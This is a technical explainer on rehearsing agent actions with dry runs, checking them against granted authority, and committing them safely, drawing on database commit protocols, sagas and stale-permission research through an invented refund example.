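# Dry-run simulation before consequential actions: rehearsing an action, checking it against authority, and committing it

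## The steps of a rehearsed action, from proposal to execution

A dry run, or simulation, is a rehearsal that reports what an action would do without carrying it out. Engineers use dry runs before actions where a mistake could do serious damage, such as a payment, a mass deletion or a change to a running service. The rehearsal is usually one part of a longer procedure. A person or program also has to check that the actor is authorized to cause the expected outcome, and the system that executes the action has to confirm that this check still holds.

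The procedure matters more now that companies use software agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a payment interface or a command line. An agent may read a record, reason about it, wait an hour for a manager's approval and then act on the record after a colleague has edited it. Databases have long had a related protocol, two-phase commit, in which all participants first promise that they can commit and then all commit or all abort. But an agent's work rarely fits inside one database transaction. Lyu, Ren and colleagues point out in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (2026) that it can span databases, outside services, documents and long pauses, which makes holding a transaction open throughout impractical.

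### The sequence

In an invented example, a travel agency lets a software agent issue refunds, and a manager has permitted the agent to refund up to €200 in total on booking 310. Nobody has refunded anything on the booking yet. The booking's record is at version 7, and the booking system raises the version number by one at every change.

The agent first proposes an exact effect by specifying the operation, its target and its full arguments, such as "refund €180 on booking 310 to the card that paid for it." "Compensate the customer" would be too loose, because the approver wouldn't know the amount or the account. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes an effect by an identifier, a target, an operation and a digest, which is a short fingerprint computed from the request's content that changes if the content does. Under this scheme, an approval to update ticket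 42 gives no authority over ticket 99, even if the approval is still in force and neither ticket has changed.

The next step is the dry run, which returns a predicted effect: €180 will leave the agency's account, and total refunds on booking 310 will rise from zero to €180. The prediction can come from a service mode that computes the result without writing anything, from a language model's estimate, or from carrying out the action in an isolated copy. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) takes the last approach with file changes. Its prototype applies the changes to a private view of the workspace, where the agent can read back its provisional edits, and holds outgoing messages in an outbox. A reviewer can read those messages before they are sent, but the outbox doesn't show what the recipient's system would do with them.

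A policy program or a person then compares the predicted effect with the grant, which is permission for a stated effect from someone entitled to give it. The grant applies only while certain facts, called its premises, remain true. In the invented case, one premise is that earlier refunds plus the new one stay within €200. Lyu and colleagues list five premises for a similar refund of 80 GBP: the shop delivered the order, the goods had a defect, nobody has already refunded the order, 80 GBP is within the agent's limit, and the agent has authority to issue refunds. A program must be able to test each premise again later. The language model's written reasoning may help an auditor, but in Lyu and colleagues' design it cannot release a payment.

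Approval can take minutes or days, so the runtime (the software that runs the agent and passes its requests to tools) attaches a version number, an expiry time and an identifier to the dry run's result. The version number records which state of the booking the dry run used. The expiry time limits how long anyone may rely on the result. The identifier ties the approval to this one proposal, so the agent cannot use it for a different refund or more than once. In Cordon, for instance, a person's approval holds for one action, one destination and one time window. Other designs have the service sign its terms as an offer, or set aside a single-use reservation for the exact effect.

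The reliability of a version check depends on who records the version number. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared numbers that the runtime recorded with numbers that a language model copied into its own request. A model can write 8 when the record is at version 7. If another user's change then moves the record to version 8, the numbers match and the check passes by accident.

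The executing service, here the payment service, then carries out the action at the commit point, the last moment when the system can still withhold the effect. The checked facts can change between the earlier check and this moment, an interval called the check-use gap. MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in a public list of software weaknesses, describes this problem in ordinary software as a "time-of-check time-of-use race condition".

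To close the gap, the service has to check its conditions and make the write in one indivisible step. A database command can do this by recording the refund only if the version is still 7. Such a condition is called a commit guard. If the check and the write are separate steps, another write can happen between them, even if they are only a millisecond apart.

A guard has to test more than the age of the data. *TomasuLLM* (2026), a system that runs an agent's likely next actions early in an isolated layer, sets four conditions for using the early work. The action must be the one the agent has now chosen, the data it read must be current, its recorded output must fit a standard form, and the system must still be able to apply its effects.

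Once the money has moved, the runtime compares the real effect with the predicted one. This step is easy to skip when the service has reported success. But the connection may fail after the payment service executes the refund and before the confirmation arrives. An agent that treats a missing confirmation as failure and tries again would then pay the customer twice, unless the service has stored the request's identifier and can recognise the repeat. After a crash, Chen and colleagues' system, Cordon, does not resend a message it has already dispatched unless it has evidence that the dispatch never completed.

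### Three separate questions

The dry run predicts what the action will do. The comparison with the grant of authority checks whether the action is allowed, and the check at the commit point confirms whether both answers still hold at the moment of execution.

A good answer to one of these questions does not make up for a bad answer to another. A refund can be simulated perfectly and still be forbidden, and an approval can be entirely proper even though the prediction behind it was wrong from the start. In most designs, the service's check at the commit point confirms only that certain recorded facts have not changed or that certain conditions still hold. The service does not repeat the whole rehearsal, so it relies on the original prediction being correct.

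On whether the answers still hold, Lyu and colleagues also distinguish a change to a record from a change that removes the reason for the action. In their refund example, a manager may lower the agent's limit from 100 to 90, which changes the record but leaves a refund of 80 as justified as before. If the limit drops to 50, the refund is no longer justified. A version number changes in both cases, so it cannot be used to distinguish them.

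### The refund under four conditions

The invented refund shows which problems each check catches. Suppose the agent has its prediction of €180, its approval and its version number, and one of four things happens before the payment service acts. The table gives the true answers to three tests the service could run at the commit point. A "no" stops the refund if the service runs that test.

| What happens first | Is the record still at version 7? | Would total refunds stay within €200? | Is the grant still in force? |
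|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk refunds €60 | No, version 8 | No, €240 | Yes |
| The manager withdraws the grant | Yes | Yes, €180 | No |
| A clerk adds a harmless note | No, version 8 | Yes, €180 | Yes |
| Nothing changes, but the bank will add a €25 fee that the simulator did not model | Yes | Yes, €180 | Yes |

When the clerk refunds €60, either of two guards prevents the overpayment. A version guard blocks it because the record has moved from version 7 to version 8. A predicate guard tests the safety condition itself, whatever the version number. It adds €60 to €180 and blocks the overpayment because the total of €240 exceeds the ceiling. Checking only that the manager's grant is still in force would not prevent the overpayment, since she never withdrew the grant.

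The version guard works here because both refunds change the same record. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) describes a case where two actions change different records. A team has spent 9 of its 10 daily credits, and two agents each ask to transfer 1 credit from different accounts. Each request is within the limit when the policy program checks it, but both go through, and the team has then spent 11 credits. The two writes don't conflict because they share only the budget. Peng and Wu call this stale authorization. The travel agency would have the same problem if the manager had capped refunds for the whole day instead of for one booking. A clerk's refund on booking 311 could use up the allowance but leave booking 310 at version 7, so the guard would not detect the change.

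The version guard doesn't catch the withdrawn grant. Nobody has changed the booking, so the version is still 7, and the total of €180 is still under €200. Only rechecking the grant would show that the refund would now be an unauthorized commit, an effect executed without a valid grant for it at the commit point. Santos-Grueiro describes the same situation with a software release. The owner revokes the sole approval for a deployment, while the program, its destination and its specification stay the same. A check on those resources succeeds, and the service delivers the release and reports success.

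Rereading the grant is harder when the approvals are in one system and the bookings in another. The booking database can lock its own record while it writes, but the manager can still withdraw her permission in the other system during that time. Lyu and colleagues note that a condition on the target record does not protect a policy or an authorization kept outside it. The service then needs something that ties the permission to the write, such as a reservation or a transaction that covers both systems.

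When the clerk adds the harmless note "customer prefers email", the version becomes 8, and the version guard blocks the refund even though it is still correct. A predicate guard would allow it. With the version guard, the agent has to rehearse again and perhaps ask the manager again, and it may have to do so repeatedly on a record that people edit all day.

The predicate guard, however, depends on its writer having chosen the right conditions. If the clerk's note had read "customer has already recovered the money through her card company", a guard that tests only the refund total would have allowed the refund, and she would have been paid twice. The cruder version guard would have stopped the payment and given someone a reason to look. When Zheng and colleagues tested hazards outside the guard's declared conditions, their predicate guard let them through. A version guard therefore suits records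 that seldom change or whose dangerous changes are hard to list in advance, while a predicate guard suits records that change often and have a few well-understood conditions.

The checks do not catch the bank fee. It is true that the version is 7, the grant is in force, and the refund is €180, but with the fee the agency's account falls by €205. A second check of authority compares the proposed refund with the permission and the records behind it, none of which include the fee. Running the same simulator again would return €180 again. Santos-Grueiro therefore does not count facts that the policy omits among the things commit-time authorization can guarantee.

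The runtime detects the discrepancy only when it compares the predicted €180 with the actual €205. Whether the agent exceeded its permission depends on what the manager meant. Read literally, her grant limits refunds, and the customer received €180. If she meant the total cost to the agency, the payment exceeded the limit by €5. To prevent this, the agency would need a grant that specifies whether fees count, and either a simulator that includes the bank's charges or a binding statement of the full charge from the bank before execution.

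### What can still be undone

How much a late discovery matters depends on the kind of effect. The system can undo a reversible effect by restoring the earlier state, as when it edits a file and keeps the original. A compensable effect cannot be undone, but a later action can offset it. An irreversible effect can be neither undone nor offset.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) uses a travel booking to show how actions differ in how easily they can be undone. The agent places a refundable hold on a flight, reserves a hotel that charges for cancellation, and sends a confirmation email. If the trip falls through, it can release the flight for free and cancel the hotel for a fee, but it cannot recall the email. The Atomix runtime therefore makes the reservations immediately and cancels them in reverse order if the booking fails. It reports the email to the agent as queued and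 sends it only when the whole booking commits.

Compensation may not fully undo an action. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern*, a guide for designers of cloud software, prescribes a series of compensating transactions that undo completed steps when a later step fails. By then, other people may have acted on the effects of those steps. A hotel that receives a reservation at noon and a cancellation at one may have turned away another guest in between. In the invented refund, the agency could ask the customer to return €180, but she might refuse, and the bank might keep its €25 either way. For this reason, Chen and colleagues offer true rollback only for local state that their system controls. For effects outside it, they can delay the release, keep a record and, after release, help someone compensate.

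Rehearsal is most useful when no later action can repair a mistake, but such actions are often the hardest to rehearse because they depend on a bank, a recipient or another party that may not offer a dry run. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a rough estimate of how often agents take irreversible actions. Anthropic had its Claude models classify a sample of 998,481 tool calls made through its public interface. About 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way.

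Those figures call for caution because they cover one provider, Claude judged each call in isolation, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where one task can produce a long run of file edits, so the low share of irreversible actions is weak evidence about agents that handle payments.

### Kinds of evidence

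Five kinds of evidence bear on whether these procedures work, and they support different claims. A mathematical proof can establish that, under its assumptions, no unauthorized commit occurs in any run of a model. Santos-Grueiro's proofs assume, among other things, that every protected effect passes through the checking service and that the service checks and writes in one step. Engineers and auditors would have to check whether a particular company's payment system satisfies those assumptions. A protocol design shows how the parts could fit together and which component has to be trustworthy, but not whether anyone has built the system or whether it would work under real traffic.

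Controlled experiments measure how often a guard stops bad actions and how often it blocks good ones, under conditions the experimenters chose. Large counts can mislead. For example, the 210,000 executions Lyu and colleagues report repeat 15 distinct cases. Most work on language-model agents consists of preprints from 2025 and 2026 in which researchers test their own systems.

In the documentation of deployed tools, vendors state what a dry run covers and sometimes what it leaves out. Reported failures, such as the seventeen security advisories that Santos-Grueiro collected from three agent products, show that an executed action can fall outside its approval in deployed software. We can't calculate a failure rate from these reports because nobody knows how many approved actions went as planned or how many failures went unreported.

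## What database theory shows about preparing and committing

Database researchers studied the gap between checking and acting decades before companies gave language models access to payment systems. Their basic unit is the transaction, a group of operations that a database carries out completely or not at all. The travel agency's refund needs at least two writes, one to take €180 out of the agency's account and one to raise the refund total on booking 310. If the system crashed between them, the customer would have her money while the booking still showed no refund, and the agent could pay her again.

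In *The Transaction Concept* (1981), Gray traced the idea of a transaction to contract law, where parties negotiate for as long as they like and then bind themselves in a single act. He named three properties of a transaction: atomicity, consistency and durability. Härder and Reuter added isolation when they coined the acronym ACID in 1983. Atomicity means either all of a transaction's effects happen or none do. Consistency means a transaction takes the data from one state that obeys the rules to another. Isolation keeps concurrent transactions from interfering with one another, ideally so that the result is the same as if they had run one at a time. Durability means the effects of a committed transaction survive a crash.

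Consistency covers only the rules built into the database or its programs. If the €200 ceiling is a constraint in the bookings database, the database rejects any refund that would exceed it. If the ceiling exists only in the manager's email, the database can commit refunds totaling €240 without violating any of the four properties.

### Two-phase commit, message by message

A single database can make writes atomic by keeping a log. This is harder when the refund total is in a bookings database and the money is in a payments database, because either one can fail alone. In two-phase commit, one program, the coordinator, decides whether to commit for all the systems involved, called participants. *Transaction Management in the R\* Distributed Database Management System* (Mohan, Lindsay and Obermarck, 1986) sets out the messages and log records for an experimental IBM database. Some log records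 are "forced", meaning the program waits until the record is in storage that survives a crash before continuing.

1. The coordinator sends every participant a prepare request. By then, each participant has done its share of the work provisionally and can still undo it.
2. A willing participant forces a prepare record to its log. The record names the transaction, the coordinator and the exclusive locks that the participant holds on its data.
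3. The participant then votes yes, and from that moment it may neither commit nor abort on its own. An unwilling participant forces an abort record, votes no, undoes its work and releases its locks at once, because a single no vote stops the transaction.
4. If all the votes are yes, the coordinator forces a commit record to its own log and sends everyone a commit message. Otherwise it forces an abort record and sends abort messages to the participants that voted yes or have not answered.
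5. Each participant forces a record of the decision, sends an acknowledgement and finishes its part. After the last acknowledgement, the coordinator can forget the transaction.

With two participants, a successful commit takes eight messages and five forced writes.

A database must write its prepare record before it votes yes. Suppose the payments database voted first and crashed before writing the record. After restarting, it would have no record of the vote and would undo its work, as the protocol requires for any unfinished transaction. Meanwhile, the coordinator might have counted the yes vote and sent the bookings database a commit message, so the booking would show a refund that was never paid.

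In Gray's description, a participant that votes yes gives up the right to abort on its own. According to lecture notes from the University of Washington, it must also durably store everything it needs to honor that vote. For the refund, the payments database has to save the request and reserve €180 so that no other payment can use it before the decision arrives.

The commit point in this protocol is the moment the coordinator's commit record is safely in its log. The payments database, which moves the money, receives the decision later and must carry it out. This conflicts with checking authority again at execution, because the database can no longer abort if the manager withdraws her permission after it has voted yes. The agency could check the grant just before the vote and accept that a later withdrawal comes too late. It could also make the system that stores the grants a participant.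 That system would then lock the grant when it voted, and the manager's withdrawal would have to wait until the refund had gone through or failed.

### When a participant has to wait

Most failures cause no lasting difficulty. If a participant crashes before voting, the coordinator aborts the transaction. If the coordinator crashes before a participant has voted yes, that participant can abort. Failures after a yes vote are harder to resolve. *Nonblocking Commit Protocols* (Skeen, 1981) describes a case with three sites in which the coordinator and one other site crash after the third site has voted yes but before it has received the decision.

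In the refund, let the bookings database be the survivor. It has voted yes, and both the coordinator and the payments database are now silent. Two different histories fit everything it has seen:

- The payments database found too little money in the account, voted no and undid its part before it crashed. The refund never happened.
- The payments database voted yes, received the commit message and paid the €180. The crash came before the coordinator's message to the bookings database went out.

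If the bookings database commits under the first history, it records a refund that the customer never received. If it aborts under the second, she has her €180, but the refund total goes back to zero and the agent can pay her again. The database can't work out which history happened, because that information is in the log of a machine that is down. It must wait and keep its locks on booking 310, which database researchers call blocking, and a clerk who wants to change the booking has to wait too.

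The number of failures needed to block a transaction depends on when a decision becomes final. Skeen puts the minimum at two. Gray and Lamport (2004), in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, say that the coordinator's failure alone is enough if every participant has already reported that it is prepared. Gray and Lamport are right under the rules that Mohan and colleagues describe, because the coordinator may have logged the commit and told the user about it just before crashing, without reaching either database. If the two databases then exchanged their states and agreed to abort, they would be aborting a transaction that had already committed.

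Blocking is rare on a company's own network, where a crashed coordinator restarts from its log. It is more serious when the participants belong to different companies, since one company's outage can keep another company's records locked.

### What a third phase adds

Skeen derives his remedy by listing, for each state a site can be in, the states the other sites might be in at the same time. In two-phase commit, while one site has voted yes and is waiting, another may have either committed or aborted. He proves that a protocol avoids blocking only if it has no state in which both outcomes are possible at another site, and no state in which another site may have committed before it can be known locally that all the votes were yes.

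Three-phase commit adds one state between waiting and committing. After every site votes yes, the coordinator sends a "prepare to commit" message, and it sends the commit message only after every site has acknowledged the first one. If the coordinator crashes, the surviving sites choose a replacement, which decides from its own state. A replacement that is still waiting can safely abort, because no site commits until every site has left the waiting state. A replacement that has received the "prepare to commit" message can safely commit, because the coordinator sends that message only when every site has voted yes. Before announcing the decision, the replacement moves all the other survivors into its own state, so that if it crashes too, the next replacement will reach the same decision.

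Skeen assumes that the network never fails and reliably reports which sites have crashed. *Consus* (2016), a paper on a database protocol, notes that three-phase commit depends on a fail-stop model, in which failed machines stop and the others can detect it. But real networks also lose messages and split into parts. Suppose the payments database has received the extra message and the bookings database has not, and then they lose contact with each other and with the coordinator. Each acts as if the others have crashed. Following the same rule, the payments database commits and the bookings database aborts. Two-phase commit would have blocked in this situation, which is inconvenient but leaves the records correct.

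Gray and Lamport wrote in 2004 that they knew of no earlier non-blocking protocol with a complete algorithm that had been proved correct against a clear condition. One gap they cite is the case where a participant hears from two machines that both claim to be the current coordinator. Their solution, Paxos Commit, spreads the decision over several coordinators that agree by majority. With 2F+1 coordinators, the protocol makes progress if at least F+1 are working, so with three coordinators it can tolerate the loss of one. Two-phase commit is the case where F is zero. Google's Spanner database takes a related approach. According to *Consus*, it keeps ordinary two-phase commit but replicates each participant, so a participant can still respond after losing one machine.

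Gray and Lamport cite Fischer, Lynch and Paterson's proof that no deterministic protocol can guarantee both agreement and progress if even one process may fail and messages may take arbitrarily long. Paxos Commit therefore guarantees progress only while enough of the network responds in time.

### Optimistic concurrency control

Two-phase commit coordinates several systems. A single database must also keep transactions that run at the same time from interfering with each other. It usually does this by locking each record on first use and making other transactions wait. Kung and Robinson, in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, proposed doing without such locks where conflicts are unlikely. Each transaction proceeds on the assumption that no other will interfere, and the database restarts it if one does.

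In optimistic concurrency control, each transaction has three phases. In the read phase, it reads data and makes its changes in a private workspace where other transactions cannot see them, according to lecture slides from Georgia Tech. In the validation phase, the database checks whether another transaction has interfered. In the write phase, it installs the private changes. According to study notes on the paper *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control (1981)*, the simpler version of the method validates and writes in one atomic step.

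Suppose the database numbers its transactions as they commit, and the refund starts reading when number 40 is the latest. By the time it is ready to write, numbers 41, 42 and 43 have committed. The database compares what those three wrote with what the refund read. If number 42 changed booking 310, the refund starts again. If there is no overlap, the database installs the refund as number 44 before any other transaction commits.

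A version guard applies this validation to a single record. Full validation covers everything the transaction read, which matters in Peng and Wu's case of two agents spending the last credit of a shared daily budget from separate accounts. If both transactions read and update the budget total, validation rejects the slower one even though the accounts differ. This works only if the policy program reads the total inside the transaction. Summing individual transfers to get the total needs more care, because a newly inserted transfer is not among the records that the earlier sum read. Database textbooks call such a record a phantom.

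Like the version guard, optimistic control works poorly on busy records, because even a harmless note added by a clerk forces the refund to restart. A restart takes an ordinary program a few milliseconds, but an agent may need another approval.

### Where a dry run fits

A successful dry run is more like the read phase of optimistic control than the first half of a two-phase commit, even though the latter also comes before execution and can return something like "this will work". In both a dry run and the read phase, a program looks at the current state, works out what would change and keeps the result private. It holds no locks, nobody has promised to commit the change, and the program can discard the result without affecting others.

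One way to tell a promise from a prediction is to check what the service must do after a crash. A payments database that voted yes and then restarted must find its prepare record, reacquire its locks and get the decision from the coordinator. A payment service that answered a dry run of a refund and then restarted has no obligation to honor that answer, and it may refuse the identical refund a second later because another payment has emptied the account.

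Most dry runs do less than a transaction's read phase, which produces the actual changes that the write phase then installs. A typical dry run produces only a description, and the service later carries out the operation from scratch, possibly with different code. The bank's €25 fee in the refund example could go unnoticed because no part of the rehearsal became part of the payment. A system that runs the action in a private copy and then publishes its contents is closer to what Kung and Robinson had in mind.

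A dry run also seldom returns a list of the facts it depended on. Without that list, later validation has nothing to compare, so the runtime has to attach version numbers to the result. A dry run amounts to optimistic control only when combined with recorded versions and an atomic check at the write.

| Answer | Does it bind the service? | What does the service hold meanwhile? | How does it fail? |
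|---|---|---|---|
| Dry run succeeds | No | Nothing | The data change before execution, or the simulator left something out, and the prediction is wrong |
| Optimistic validation passes | Only for the write that follows in the same step | Nothing while the transaction reads, then brief exclusive control during the check and write | Another transaction has changed something it read, so the work starts again, perhaps many times |
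| Participant votes yes | Yes, until the coordinator decides | Locks on the data and a durable record of the promise | The coordinator becomes unreachable, and the data stay locked |
| Service grants a reservation | Yes, until it expires or the holder uses it | The money, seat or other resource needed for one exact effect | It expires before the agent uses it, or sits unused while others need the resource |

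A reservation, such as an airline's hold on a seat until six o'clock, looks like a yes vote with a time limit. The time limit removes the risk of waiting forever, but it also removes the guarantee that all participants reach the same outcome. Suppose the bookings database could vote yes "until 12:05". The coordinator collects the votes and commits at 12:04, but its message reaches the bookings database at 12:06. By then the bookings database has released its locks and dropped the change, while the payments database has sent the money. Someone then has to repair the difference. Companies that don't control each other's computers often accept this tradeoff because they would rather make an occasional repair than let an outsider lock their records indefinitely.

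None of the four answers shows whether the agent is allowed to make the refund. A yes vote means that the payments database can carry out the payment. It covers the manager's permission only if someone has set the database to check that permission before it votes.

### Compensation in place of rollback

Locks and votes suit transactions that last a second or two. In 1981, Gray estimated that the largest airlines and banks had about 10,000 terminals but only about 100 active transactions at any instant. He expected trouble when transactions lasted for days, because of deadlocks, in which transactions wait for each other in a circle. The deadlock rate rises with the square of the number of transactions running at once and with the fourth power of their size, so doubling the size of every transaction multiplies deadlocks by sixteen. An agent that holds its locks while it waits for a manager's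 approval is running one of these long transactions.

Gray's example was a travel agent. The customer thinks of the trip as one transaction, but each booking with an airline or a hotel is a complete transaction for the company that takes it. The travel agent cannot abort a booking that has committed and has to cancel it with a new transaction. Gray proposed that each completed step return the name and details of the transaction that would reverse it. The system would keep these in a log that users could see. If nothing else worked, the reversing transaction might just send a person a message asking for help.

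*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) gave this arrangement its name. A saga is a long transaction divided into a sequence of ordinary transactions, and other transactions can run between them. The database guarantees that either all of the steps complete or compensating transactions make up for the completed ones. If a saga has steps T1, T2 and T3 and the third fails, the database runs T1, T2, C2 and C1, where C2 compensates for T2 and C1 for T1.

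Sagas avoid long locks by giving up isolation, since each step becomes visible as soon as it commits. Compensation therefore cannot simply restore the old value. Suppose the agent's refund raises the refund total on booking 310 from zero to €180, and a clerk then adds a €10 goodwill refund. If the agent's refund fails later and the database restores the old total of zero, the clerk's €10 disappears from the record. Subtracting €180 leaves the correct €10. Gray therefore recommended recording the amount of the change, since additions and subtractions give the same result in any order. He admitted that nobody knew how far the technique would extend.

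Compensating transactions can fail as well. If the customer has closed her bank account, or a hotel no longer accepts free cancellations, the saga stops halfway. A dry run before the first step could help by also predicting what each cancellation would cost and whether the provider would still accept it.

### Joining a commit protocol, and doing without one

A service needs more than a preview function to take part in two-phase commit. The XA specification, which the X/Open industry group published in 1991, defines the calls between a coordinator and a database. The database must be able to start work under a transaction identifier that the coordinator supplies, then prepare, commit or roll back that work on request. It must also list the transactions that were prepared when it crashed, so that the coordinator can finish them. WS-AtomicTransaction, a standard from the OASIS consortium, provides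 a similar exchange for web services. A service registers with a coordinator and answers a prepare message by saying that it is prepared, that it has aborted, or that it only read data and can skip the second phase. Mohan and colleagues used the same shortcut for read-only participants in the 1980s.

XA allows an exception to these promises. A database that has waited too long in the prepared state may commit or roll back on its own, which the standard calls a heuristic decision. If the result differs from the coordinator's decision, the two systems will have conflicting records of whether the refund happened. The database must then report the mismatch and keep a record of it until the coordinator signals that the record can be discarded. In practice, an administrator may have to choose between leaving a table locked and risking an inconsistency.

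Joining also requires trust, because the service lets an outside coordinator decide how long its data stay locked. Two databases within one company can accept that, but a card processor with thousands of customers has little reason to let any one of them freeze its records. Ordinary email can't join because it has no prepared state.

If exactly one service, such as the payment company, cannot prepare, the coordinator can call it last. The coordinator first collects yes votes from all the other participants, then requests the payment. The others commit if the payment succeeds and abort if it fails. The remaining risk is that the coordinator crashes after sending the payment request but before recording the reply. When it restarts, it can find out whether the money moved only if the payment company lets it look up the request by its identifier. The other participants keep their locks until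 it finds out.

The method does not work with two such services. If a refund involves both an outside payment company and an email to the customer, only one of them can go last. The email is the natural choice, because a missing email is easier to fix than an email confirming a payment that failed.

Gray had a general rule for actions that nobody can undo, such as dispensing cash, which he called real actions. The system writes the action to its log as an intention, carries it out only after the transaction has committed, and gives it a sequence number so that repeating it after a crash has no effect. Atomix follows the same rule when it holds the confirmation email until the whole booking commits. Many business systems save the outgoing email as a row in the same database as the refund, and a separate program sends it later. The decision to send the email is then atomic with the refund,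 but the delivery is not, because the program may crash after handing over the message and before marking it as sent, and then send it again.

For a service with no prepare step, only partial measures therefore remain: delaying the action, putting the least reversible action last, making repeats harmless, and compensating when something goes wrong. A dry run helps to choose the order and catch foreseeable failures, but it cannot replace the vote that the service would return in a prepare step.

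### ACID terms in agent systems

Researchers have begun to describe agents in database terms, sometimes with much weaker guarantees than a database provides. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) defines an agentic transaction as a bounded series of steps, each consisting of the model's context, its tool action and the resulting feedback. The transaction commits only if it meets the task's conditions. Otherwise, the system rolls back its effects or compensates for them.

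They give each ACID property a "semantic" counterpart. Semantic atomicity makes effects visible only after the required operations and checks succeed. Semantic consistency lets the model's steps vary between runs but requires the final result to meet the task's conditions and fit the evidence. Semantic isolation keeps concurrent agents from interfering with each other through shared files, memories, prompts or tool budgets, as well as through database records. Semantic durability preserves the results and their supporting evidence so that someone can reconstruct what happened without the model's temporary context.

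The prototype, ACID-Agent, works on data analysis. It explores the data, runs code, checks the outcome, and then either adds the result to an append-only workspace or discards it and tries again, with at most two retries per unit of work. As part of the check, a small language model estimates how probable the agent's code is with and without the evidence the agent gathered. If the evidence makes little difference, the system treats the code as poorly supported and retries. This score is an estimate of whether the answer is sound, unlike a participant's vote, which commits a service to an outcome.

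Sun and colleagues tested the prototype on KramaBench, a set of 104 data-science tasks. With Qwen3.5-397B, ACID-Agent scored 74.6% and Anthropic's Claude Code, running on the same model, scored 64.0%. With GLM-5.2, the gap was smaller, 77.4% against 74.2%, and the average cost per task rose from $0.12 to $0.61. In one of the benchmark's six subject areas, the score fell from 90.0% to 78.3% when the researchers let failed attempts write to the shared workspace and memory. Discarding failed work therefore seems to help the agent on later steps, although this comparison covers only that subject area and one model.

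The experiment did not test the guarantees that make ACID valuable in a database. The researchers did not crash the system halfway through a commit, run conflicting transactions against shared records, or attempt effects outside the workspace such as payments. They define atomicity to include external actions, but apply rollback or compensation only to "recoverable effects", so the guarantee does not cover an email that has already been sent. Their scores are evidence that staged work improves data analysis, but not that a payment agent built this way would avoid paying twice.

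*VST* (Li, Liu and Liu, 2026) uses similar vocabulary and is unusually explicit about what it leaves out. Its system searches for signals that might predict stock returns, using two groups of agents that repeatedly propose and evaluate ideas. To save time, a model predicts the guidance the agents would receive several rounds later. The agents then do real work from that prediction in a scratch area, and a controller either accepts the whole result or discards it. The agents' actual output must pass four levels of checks to be accepted, so the controller does not act on the forecast itself.

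One of these levels tests whether the two groups' outputs fit together, for instance whether every signal that one group scores exists in the other group's output. Li and colleagues call it a validation phase in the sense of optimistic concurrency control. They concede that their three consistency checks are not exhaustive and would miss other kinds of conflict. The system achieves isolation by running only one speculative transaction at a time.

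The abstract states that a rejected result rolls back to the exact prior state. The paper later claims only "best-effort restoration" of the stores the system tracks, and it disclaims both crash-atomicity and durability. By "atomic commit" it means that the controller installs the accepted result as one logical step, provided nothing fails during the installation. That step updates several stores, including the pool of signals, the report memory and the libraries of learned skills. If the process crashed after updating the first store but before updating the second, the system would have no write-ahead log (the record a database writes before changing its data) from which to determine whether to finish the update or undo it.

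## What has been proved about authority at the moment of commit

A commit protocol gets several systems to agree on one outcome, but it doesn't check whether the agent still has permission to cause it. Security researchers studied stale permissions, mostly in shared documents and cloud databases, long before companies used software agents. Recent work on agents defines exactly what counts as valid authority at the moment of commit and proves results about services that check it.

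### Stale permission before software agents

In most distributed systems, the computer that enforces a permission uses a copy of the information the permission depends on. *Stale-Safe Security Properties for Group-Based Secure Information Sharing* (Krishnan, Niu and colleagues, 2008) studies a group whose members share encrypted documents. A central server keeps the membership records, and each member's machine holds a copy so the member can read documents offline. The machine refreshes its copy from time to time.

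Suppose the administrator removes a member just after her machine has refreshed. Until the next refresh, the machine still treats her as a member. She can reopen a document that was already in the group, which does limited harm because she was entitled to read it before. But she can also open a document that someone added after the refresh, which she never had any right to read.

Krishnan and colleagues defined two main properties in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. Under weak stale-safety, a system performs an action only if its latest refresh, which may have happened before the request, showed that the action was authorized. This rule blocks the newly added document because no refresh has covered it yet. Strong stale-safety requires a refresh to confirm the authorization after the request and before the action. Stricter versions of both properties also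 limit how old the confirmation and the request may be.

Krishnan and colleagues warn that the weak property is risky for writes, because other people may use the changed data before anyone can undo the change. A removed member might add malicious code that the rest of the group then runs. A refund is a write, so the strong property suits it better. An approval that the service last checked at ten would not be enough for a payment the agent requests at eleven. But even the strong property only narrows the check-use gap, because the manager can still withdraw her approval between the refresh and the action.

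Usage control extends traditional access control, which decides only whether a user is authorized. In *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, Park and Sandhu (2004) added obligations, which someone has to fulfil (accepting a license, for example), and conditions, which concern the surroundings, such as the time of day. They also added continuity, which means that the system keeps checking while the access lasts, and mutability, which means that using a permission can change the facts behind later decisions. Zhang, Parisi-Presicce and colleagues, in *Formal Model and Policy Specification of Usage Control*, later specified the model in an extension of Lamport's temporal logic of actions.

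Continuity works well for a video stream, which a service can cut off halfway. It helps less with a refund, which is over as soon as the service writes it. Mutability is more relevant to refunds, since each one uses up part of an allowance.

### Adding permission to the vote

*Enforcing Policy and Data Consistency of Cloud Transactions* (Iskander, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2011) puts the permission check inside two-phase commit. In its example, a sales representative named Bob reads a customer database after proving his job, sales region and location. The database gives him a credential that records his right to read. His company then moves him to another region and changes its access policy, but the new policy has not yet reached every server. Bob shows the credential to the inventory database, which still has the old policy and gives him access.

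An ordinary yes vote could hide this problem, because the coordinator can't tell which version of the policy a participant used. In two-phase validation commit, each participant therefore returns three values:

- yes or no, for whether its data would still obey the database's rules
- true or false, for whether the transaction is authorized
- the version number of every policy it used to decide

If any participant replies no, the coordinator aborts the transaction. Otherwise it finds the highest policy version number among the replies and tells any participant with an older version to update and evaluate again. Once all participants have used the same version, the coordinator commits if every authorization result is true and aborts if any is false.

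With two participants, this takes the same eight messages as an ordinary commit when the policy versions already match, and at most twelve when they don't. It still needs five forced log writes, but each participant must also log its policy versions with its vote.

View consistency, as Iskander and colleagues call it, guarantees only that the databases hold matching versions of the policy, so both copies may be outdated. Global consistency requires the latest version, which the coordinator requests from a master server. The coordinator may need further rounds if the policy changes again during the exchange.

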